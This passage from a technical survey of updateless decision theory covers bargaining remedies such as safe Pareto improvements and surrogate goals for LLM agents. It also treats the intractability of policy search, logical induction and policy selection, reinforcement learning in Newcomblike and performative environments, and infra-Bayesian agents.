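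*Ultimatum Game* would apply the rule even to a simple robot that rejects everything below $9, as long as somebody designed it. Otherwise, agents could profit by turning themselves into such robots. A farmer shouldn't refuse an "unfair" harvest from a field, though, because the field isn't responding to anyone's policy. A committed Alice is hard to classify because she can no longer respond to Bob's policy, but that policy might have influenced the decision that committed her. No one has derived the rule, or the fair share it relies on, from a decision theory.

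### Reopening a policy

Another remedy lets an agent reconsider when it thinks of a possibility it had missed. *Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes this from ordinary updating, which concerns only possibilities the agent already had in mind. When an *open-minded* agent thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the start, then follows the policy that is best by that prior among those still available. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its original plan.

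The post's example is a game of *Chicken*, in which two players each dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash disastrously and Alice gets −10. Her opponent predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. If she will always dare, he swerves and she gets 0. If she will swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1, so she plans to dare.

She then sees him dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy and dare no matter what. If her revised prior gives this a probability of c, her expected payoff is −10c if she always dares and −1 if she swerves when he dares. She should swerve if c is above one tenth, so an agent that considered the two kinds of opponent equally likely would swerve.

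This protects her from crashing into a crazy opponent, but a sane one can exploit it. He predicts that if he dares, she will think of crazy opponents and swerve, so he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. The post describes one open-minded policy that is best by the revised prior and another that avoids exploitation, and proves that an agent can't always have both properties. It favors the first policy, even though that policy is sometimes exploitable.

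The size of this loss depends on the game. In the demand game, suppose Alice always demands 5, which would make a sane Bob demand 5. She then sees a demand for 9 and considers that Bob may be a stubborn opponent who always demands 9. If c is her prior probability that he is, holding firm is worth 5(1 − c), while giving in is worth 1, because a sane Bob would then demand 9 as well. She should hold firm unless c is above four fifths, so she should hold firm at an even prior, even though the same prior led her to swerve in Chicken.

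Reopening the policy lets Alice correct an oversight without giving in to every show of stubbornness. But it also gives each agent a reason to behave surprisingly first, if doing so can change which possibilities the other considers. Even agents who have thought of the same possibilities may give them different probabilities.

### Making failure cheaper

The remaining remedy tries to reduce the damage from the disagreement without resolving it. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two AIs might agree to bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but to accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They don't have to agree on a fair split or predict who would have backed down.

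Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken. Each player will choose a token, "dare" or "swerve", and the players commit beforehand to real actions and payments for each combination of tokens. In the original game, each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The commitments change every payoff v to 0.5v + 2.5, so −9, 3, 5 and 1 become −2, 4, 5 and 3. Part of the gain comes from an action that neither player would normally expect, in which player 2 concedes completely and the total payoff is higher.

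The change rescales each player's payoffs without reordering them, so the token game has the same equilibria as the original. The players should therefore expect to play it the same way, and every outcome is at least as good for both as the corresponding outcome in the original.

The demand game can't be improved like this. The 9-1 and 5-5 splits are both efficient, so neither player can gain at either split without the other losing. Alice's payoffs of 9 and 5 must therefore stay the same. Any rescaling of the form mv + b that keeps two different values the same keeps every value the same, so her payoff of 0 for incompatible demands can't change either. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove a general version of this for two players, even if they can commit to destroying some of their own payoff. Payments between the players don't help here either, since compatible demands can already use up all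 10 units.

A bet with an outsider can help the players. Suppose an outside bettor thinks there is a 40% chance that their demands will clash. The players charge the bettor 4 units for a promise of the whole 10 if that happens, and they split the 4 equally. If their demands do clash, they switch to a compatible pair and give the bettor the 10. Each player ends up with 2 more than without the bet in every outcome, so their incentives don't change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that schemes with outside bettors exist for essentially any game in which the total payoff can vary. However, the bettor has to worry that players who privately expect to agree will be especially keen to sell.

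*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses programs that renegotiate instead. If two such programs make incompatible demands, each specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and the programs switch to an outcome in both sets. Each program can safely include outcomes that give the other player no more than that player would get by conceding completely. In the demand game, Alice offers to accept outcomes in which Bob gets 1, Bob offers to accept outcomes in which Alice gets 1, and the only outcome in both sets gives each of them 1.

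Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers a program of this kind. It guarantees a player at least the lowest payoff that player receives in any efficient outcome. This is better than 0 but far below 5. If the rules allowed a demand for all 10 units, the lowest efficient payoff would be 0, so the guarantee would provide no benefit.

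A better fallback can also encourage higher demands. With a fallback of 1, always demanding 9 is worth 9r + (1 − r), and being responsive is still worth 5r + (1 − r). Alice now does better by demanding 9 whenever r is above zero, not just when it is above one fifth. If both players reason this way, both demand 9 and get 1 each, so a pair that would have settled on 5 each is worse off with the fallback.

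CLR's agenda recognises this danger and considers two conditions to prevent it. The weaker condition is that an agent must make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. The stricter one adds that these must be the demands the agent would have made had it known in advance that the other side would not take part. An AI that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded 50% had it known there would be no fallback, meets only the weaker condition. The agenda leaves open which condition is necessary. DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem also assumes that players commit simultaneously and don't expect punishment for being willing to renegotiate, and the first assumption may not hold in a race.

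*Surrogate goals* apply the same idea to threats. Suppose Alice might spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob gives his AI agent a second goal, preventing Alice from burning $100, and makes the agent care about it as much as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, which is just as likely to work, and if the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested ways to build such goals into language models, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally costly substitute.

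Instructing the model worked poorly. Fine-tuning did much better, and so did a three-step method in which one prompt detects the substitute threat, a second translates it into the ordinary one, and a third answers the translation without seeing the original. The three-step method had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The fine-tuning used GPT-3.5, an old model, so the comparison may not hold for current ones. Bob also needs Alice to believe that his agent has the new goal. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments.

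### Whether the problem moves into the prior

Yudkowsky denies that updateless agents need to race. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he objects to describing them as afraid of information. An updateless agent responds to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant to protect its plans. On this view, two highly intelligent agents should find a policy that neither wastes value nor rewards bullying. His rule for unfair demands is a possible example of such a policy.

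Martín Soto, who wrote the post, accepts the description of updateless learning but not the conclusion. An updateless agent can let its action depend on what it learns, but it uses its prior to decide when to do so. Making its demand depend on Bob's commitment prevents a clash if he has committed to 9, but encourages him to commit if he hasn't. Which risk is greater depends on what the agent believes about Bob. Agents with different priors will therefore choose different policies, which may be incompatible.

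The demand game supports Soto. An agent that sets r at 0.15 should be responsive, and one that sets it at 0.25 should demand 9, even though both apply the same theory correctly. Adding acceptance probabilities, revised priors or fallbacks changes the payoffs or the threshold, but the agent still relies on beliefs about who it is likely to meet.

Those beliefs might converge as the bargainers become more intelligent. Soto doubts this, and compares bargaining to playing Go against a copy of oneself, which doesn't get easier as one improves. Smarter agents find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. The comparison is imperfect because Go has a winner and a loser, while both bargainers lose when their demands clash.

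A commenter proposed a compromise in which agents stay updateless about observations but update on whatever they work out by reasoning, so that they never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that he would gladly adopt this if he were sure everyone else would, but that some agents might commit early to exploit those who think first. He still thinks it very likely that almost all deliberation is mostly safe, because of the heuristics and values that agents will probably have, though no decision theory guarantees that they will have them.

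## Agents that cannot search every policy

The copies, drivers and bargainers in the earlier cases had few policies to compare, often only four. An agent that makes several decisions in a row soon has too many to list. Suppose it acts three times, with two actions to choose from each time, and sees one of two signals after each action. Its policy must specify an action before any signal, after each possible first signal, and after each of the four possible pairs of signals. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points and 2⁷ = 128 policies. If it acts ten times, it has 1,023 decision points and 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits.

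An agent can plan even a long sequence of decisions by working backwards if each signal depends only on what has already happened. It finds the best last action for every possible past, then the best action before that, and so on. Ten steps give 349,525 possible pasts, counting the agent's own actions as well as the signals, and a computer can go through them almost instantly. Working backwards fails when something responds to what the agent would do in a different branch, as the forecaster did with the lamp, because the best action at one point may then depend on all the rest of the policy.

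### Environments that respond to the whole policy

Let h be the signals the agent has seen so far and π its policy. A *policy-dependent environment* e gives the probability of each possible next signal for every combination of h and π. The predictors in the earlier cases fit this description. Together, π and e determine how likely each complete sequence of signals is. If U is the utility of a complete sequence, UDT1.1 chooses

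π* = the policy π that maximises E(U | π, e)

An agent can find π* by trying every policy only when the problem has few steps. The number of decision points grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of decision points.

No cleverer method can help in general. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 to an agent with one particular policy out of the 128, and 0 to any other agent. An agent that has checked 100 policies and found that they all get 0 still has no idea which of the remaining 28 gets the reward. If each of the 128 is equally likely to be the rewarded policy, each has an expected reward of 1/128, so no way of choosing is better than any other. And whatever policy a method chooses, some environment rewards every agent except those with that policy, so no method does well in every environment.

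A UDT1.1 agent has a prior over which environments are likely, as a defender can point out, but that prior has to contain a great deal of information. Even with three steps, a general environment needs a separate probability for each of 7 decision points under each of 128 policies, or 896 numbers. The formula takes these numbers as given, so an agent that never updates still depends on someone supplying this information about the world in advance.

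### Restricting how choices interact

One way forward is to consider only environments in which each choice has a fixed effect. Changing the action at one decision point then shifts the chance of a given signal by the same amount whatever the agent would do elsewhere. Let x₁ to x₇ be the probabilities of taking the second of the two actions at the seven decision points. The chance of a particular signal after a given history is then

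c + m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m₇x₇

Mathematicians call such a function *affine*. Specifying it takes 8 numbers for each of the 7 histories, so 56 numbers now describe the environment instead of 896. With ten steps, about a million numbers are enough.

Each m measures how much influence one decision has on the signal. A probability must be between 0 and 1, so the sizes of the seven m's can add up to at most 1. This rules out the password environment. An agent that has the password loses everything by changing any one of its seven actions, so each action has an influence of 1 and the total is 7.

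The limit on influence also bears on a common worry about updateless agents, that a foolish early plan might bind them forever. Suppose the agent is at a decision point it had a 20% chance of reaching, and its action there would shift the probability of the first signal by 3 percentage points. If the stakes are similar, it should mostly do what is best where it is. If it had only a 0.1% chance of reaching that point, the effect on the first signal would matter more. But the influences on that signal add up to at most 1, so on average the agent will meet at most one decision point where its influence on the signal exceeds the probability of being there. The password environment, in contrast, would control its behaviour at every step.

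An agent that cannot search every policy can still improve its policy locally. It starts with a guess about its whole policy, works out whether giving some action slightly more probability at the current decision point would help, and adjusts the policy accordingly. Even an environment that isn't affine is approximately affine for small changes to the policy, just as a short piece of a curve is nearly straight.

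Fixed effects on probabilities don't guarantee fixed effects on utility, though. Suppose an agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is ready. The monster is ready with the same probability p that the agent fights. The policy is worth

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

which is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 0.5625. Small adjustments find this optimum from either side. An agent that expects to fight with probability 0.1 gains by fighting slightly more, and one that expects 0.6 gains by fighting slightly less.

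If the game repeats, the agent doesn't need to randomise. It can fight whenever it has fought in less than a quarter of past rounds, which makes it fight about one round in four. This works only if the monster knows the long-run frequency but not the rule. If the monster worked out the rule, it would be ready for every fight, and the agent would average 0.375, less than if it always played safe.

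Local improvement can also lead to a suboptimal policy. In the coin game, two sides of one agent get $20 or $10 if their choices match. The game meets the restriction, because once the agent has chosen, its chance of getting the money varies linearly with what it would choose on the other side. But if the agent starts out taking the $20 with a probability below one third on each side, every small improvement moves it towards $10. Similar methods train large neural networks well, which is some reason for optimism, although they are not guaranteed to find the best settings. Their success in that field also does not prove that they will find good policies.

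*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* tests several methods on 61 problems with a single forgetful agent. Gurobi, a commercial program that looks for a guaranteed best policy, finished only on tiny problems. Local methods handled much larger ones. The fastest were versions of *regret matching*, which keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the agent's current mixture, then plays actions in proportion to those totals. They were often orders of magnitude faster than ordinary gradient methods and found policies at least as good. Without a guaranteed optimum for the larger problems, it is hard to tell how far the local methods' policies fall short of the best.

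### When the coin is a fact of arithmetic

An agent with limited computing power has a further problem, because it can be uncertain about mathematical facts. Suppose Omega offers the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging but replaces the coin with a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. The agent could compute the digit itself in an hour.

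Ignoring its observations is no longer enough. An agent that sets aside Omega's request but computes the digit still knows how the "coin" landed. Nor can it fall back on a standard prior, since standard probability theory gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. If c is the agent's probability that the digit is odd, a policy of paying is worth

100(1 − c) − 10c = 100 − 110c

This is $45 when c is one half, but negative once c exceeds 10/11. An agent that reasons long enough about an odd digit will therefore refuse.

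To be updateless here, the agent needs sensible probabilities for statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved. A logical inductor supplies these probabilities. *Math for AI safety* explains that the inductor prices arithmetical statements like stocks while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. Its prices must not let any trader with limited computing time and limited risk make unlimited profits.

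*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) proposes running the inductor twice. If the agent has time for n steps of reasoning, it first runs the inductor for a much smaller number f(n), such as the natural logarithm of n, which is about 14 when n is a million. It uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy, which is a program that turns later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for all n steps and gives the results to that program.

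The agent scores each policy by the outcome it would expect, at the early stage, if it learned that it had adopted that policy. This is evidential reasoning, but it avoids the problem of conditioning on an output the agent already knows it won't give, because at that stage the agent doesn't yet know its output. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, so that its estimates for policies it would otherwise never choose are based on trying them. Demski concludes that there may be no single correct set of hypotheticals, only a series of them, one for each amount of reasoning.

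If computing the digit takes more than f(n) steps, the agent chooses its policy while the digit is still uncertain, and it pays. The proposal also handles *agent simulates predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that chooses late can simulate the predictor, see what is in the opaque box, and take both boxes. The predictor can't follow all of the agent's reasoning, but it can learn that such agents take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty. If the agent instead chooses its policy early, its calculation is short enough for the predictor to repeat. The agent therefore has a reason to choose a policy of taking one box, and it gets the million.

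f is hard to choose. If the agent chooses its policy too late, it already knows the digit or the contents of the box. If it chooses too early, its probabilities mean little. After 14 steps, the inductor might estimate c at 0.99 for no good reason, and the agent would then refuse a bet that was worth $45 on any sensible estimate. A slower-growing f covers more cases, but the agent must then take "crazier possibilities" seriously. Demski calls the method "just a dirty trick which doesn't provide any insight", though one that solves more problems than the alternatives.

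Richard Ngo later suggested choosing f's role by the same method, using an even earlier stage of reasoning to decide how to use the early one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more influence to the stage with the least information. Soto uses "too early" to mean that the agent has updated on too little, and "too late" to mean that it has updated on too much. Nobody can find the right point in general without already knowing which information the agent should ignore. This seems right, so any good choice of f will depend on the problems the agent is likely to face.

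Some problems defeat the method whatever f is. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with 0, exactly when the agent crosses because of one of its random experiments. Crossing on purpose is therefore safe, but the agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. Then the agent won't cross on purpose, so if it crosses, it must be experimenting.
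3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield 0.
4. So if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, then crossing yields 0.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing yields 0.

Löb's theorem, which lets two FairBots cooperate, here stops the agent from crossing a safe bridge. Choosing a slow-growing f only delays this, because as long as f keeps growing, the agent will eventually have time to find the proof before it chooses its policy. Demski had not checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and asked what would happen if a trader who favoured crossing held 90% of the inductor's initial wealth. Demski expected the proof to bankrupt that trader but agreed that someone should check.

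Demski's later *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) is more pessimistic. Thinking longer is a kind of updating, so an agent that is supposed to avoid updating has no natural point at which to stop thinking. Ideally, its early beliefs would allow for everything it might later work out, or at least reflect how unreliable they are. Logical induction guarantees almost nothing about early beliefs, and nobody has found a prior that does better.

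The second doubt is about other agents. Two updateless agents have to choose without observing each other, which leads rivals into the race to commit. Demski suspects that agents reach a good equilibrium by learning from repeated play, real or imagined, and an updateless agent can't learn this way. A single agent can reasonably assume that it shares a prior with itself, but strangers who set aside what they have learned also set aside the experience that made their beliefs similar. Demski still thinks agents should be updateless about ordinary observations, and suggests that they might learn to act as an updateless agent would instead of starting from a fixed prior.

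### Learning when the world reacts to the policy

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. The usual theory assumes that rewards depend on the agent's situation and its action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) also lets rewards depend directly on the agent's policy.

The main example is a self-driving car. Suppose engineers test it by randomly choosing a careful or an aggressive style each day. Other drivers don't know which style is in use, so they behave the same either way, and careful driving looks better. But once people know that a fleet drives carefully, they start cutting in front of its cars, and the careful style becomes slower and less safe than it was in the test.

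Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability p with which the agent takes one box, and fills the box with that probability. The expected rewards are:

| Chance of taking one box | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average reward of the policy |
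|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes earns 5 more in every row, so the learner takes both more and more often. As it does so, it moves up the table, and its average reward falls to 5. It never discovers that the bottom row is best, because it compares actions under its current policy and doesn't compare policies. (If the predictor had instead forecast each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, the rewards would have depended only on the action, and ordinary learning would have led to one box.)

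A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it sometimes takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that any policy a value-based learner settles on is ratifiable, provided the learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimated value. They also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists when rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy.

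This is another form of the local optimality in the earlier cases. When the agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the ratifiable policies are exactly those that form a Nash equilibrium. A learner facing its copy in the prisoner's dilemma can therefore settle only on defection. In a game that pays 2 if both players choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second and 0 otherwise, three policies are ratifiable. Always choosing the first option earns 2, always choosing the second earns 1, and a mixture of the two earns 2/3.

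Sometimes a learner can't settle on a policy. In *Death in Damascus*, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the traveller's probabilities, chooses with the same ones. The traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death. Going to each city half the time is worth 5 and is the only ratifiable policy. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate never mixes evenly, so it keeps switching. Another common type of learner raises an action's probability smoothly as its estimate rises. It did settle in an asymmetric version of this game if it shifted towards the action with the highest estimate slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action problem in which that type can't settle either. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss costs 10 and a win brings 1, even the long-run frequencies of the actions seemed to oscillate forever, though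 they could not prove it.

These 2021 results apply to learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues suggested that a learner could instead learn to predict the value of a whole policy, but they were unsure how practical this would be.

Later work on *performative* reinforcement learning, in which deploying a policy changes the environment, makes the same distinction. A *performatively stable* policy is the best one for the environment it produces, while a *performatively optimal* policy earns the most, counting its effect on that environment. In the table above, taking both boxes is stable and taking one box is optimal. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier algorithms, which repeatedly retrain the agent as if its current environment were fixed, aimed only for stability.

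Chen and Huang's algorithm instead deploys pairs of slightly different policies and compares what each earns in the environment it produces. Applied to the table, it would try p = 0.6 and p = 0.4, find averages of 8 and 7, and move towards one-boxing. Chen and Huang were the first to prove that an algorithm of this kind comes arbitrarily close to the optimal policy in a reasonable number of trials. Halving the permitted error takes roughly 16 times as many trials.

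The guarantee requires the environment to react smoothly to the policy and the agent to visit every state often enough. The agent also receives a bonus for randomness, which must be large compared with the environment's reaction. Under these conditions, a policy that small changes can't improve is the best policy overall, so local search can't get stuck on a worse one. But the policy is best for a goal that includes the bonus, so in strongly reactive environments the agent may have to act more randomly than its designers would like.

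*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the smoothness condition and requires only stability. The agent may draw a policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. A mixture is *locally* stable if no alternative looks better when states are weighted by how often the agent's current policies visit them. It is *globally* stable if no alternative, even one that visits quite different states, would earn more in the environments those policies produce.

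Local stability is achievable however abruptly the environment reacts, even with several agents learning at once. Each fourfold increase in training halves the remaining gap. Global stability isn't always achievable. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which a locally stable mixture exists, but for every mixture, some alternative policy would do better by more than a fixed amount. An agent that cannot gain by small changes can therefore still lose a good deal by never considering a different plan as a whole. Neither kind of stability would lead an agent to take one box, since both hold the environment fixed while comparing alternatives.

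### Scoring policies by their worst case

*Infra-Bayesianism* is an attempt to build agents that can work with less complete priors. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives every possible environment a probability, but an infra-Bayesian agent can leave some possibilities without one, which economists call *Knightian uncertainty*. It then scores a policy by its lowest expected value across those possibilities.

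*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develop the relevant learning theory. In the later paper, a model can be a partial description that allows many different environments. An algorithm that learns to do well by the worst-case standard on every model it considers will earn roughly the highest reward that any correct one guarantees, or more. The agent therefore doesn't need a complete model of the environment, but it can still miss rewards that no correct model guarantees.

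In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first working agent of this kind. At each step, it scores a list of candidate policies by their worst case, picks the best and draws an action from it. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the policy's value in those histories to the policy's score as a fixed amount, whereas a Bayesian agent would discard it. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that saw tails would still credit a policy of paying with 50, for its half chance of $100 on heads, and a policy of refusing with nothing. Paying would then score 50 − 5 = 45, as it did before the toss.

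In a test, the agent faced Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque box. The predictor reads the agent's policy with accuracy α, where 0.5 is pure guessing. Raising the probability of taking only the opaque box by a small amount δ raises that box's expected contents by 10(2α − 1)δ dollars and costs δ dollars from the transparent box. Taking one box is therefore better when α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each accuracy, the agent chose the better option on both sides of this threshold.

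The agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it scored policies in an environment where the predictor reads the policy, and an updateless CDT agent would succeed for the same reason. The test confirms that the program works, but it is weak evidence for worst-case reasoning.

Aryal and colleagues tested infra-Bayesian and Bayesian agents on *bandits*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown rewards. When the infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for everything, it matched a Bayesian agent exactly in four such problems. In another test, the agents knew only that the first lever paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that either probability could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second lever, which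 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents chose the first, but they began certain of one extreme case. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second.

In the main experiment, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign one. *Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true world.

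| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did no better than a Bayesian with an accurate prior, but far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Letting the misinformed Bayesian explore by Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from its beliefs and acts on it, reduced its median regret only to 595.2. Caution was a disadvantage in the mostly safe worlds, where the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 99 times the Bayesian's, equivalent to 99 needless pulls of the worse lever.

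Whether the infra-Bayesian agent's caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is. If the medians are treated as typical losses, the agent loses 600 less than a Bayesian who expects safety in a risky world, and 39.2 more in a safe one. It does better on average if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. A designer who chooses the worst-case rule for lack of a good basis for estimating that probability still has to decide which dangers to include, and an agent that guards against every imaginable danger may never find anything worth doing.

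Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only problems with a few outcomes, a small set of hypotheses and no lasting states, so it never faces a growing tree of decision points. They name longer sequences of decisions as the next step. In those sequences, the fixed amount the agent carries forward is harder to calculate, because the value of a ruled-out branch depends on what the agent would have done there. With ten binary steps, the agent would again need a way to avoid comparing 2¹⁰²³ policies.
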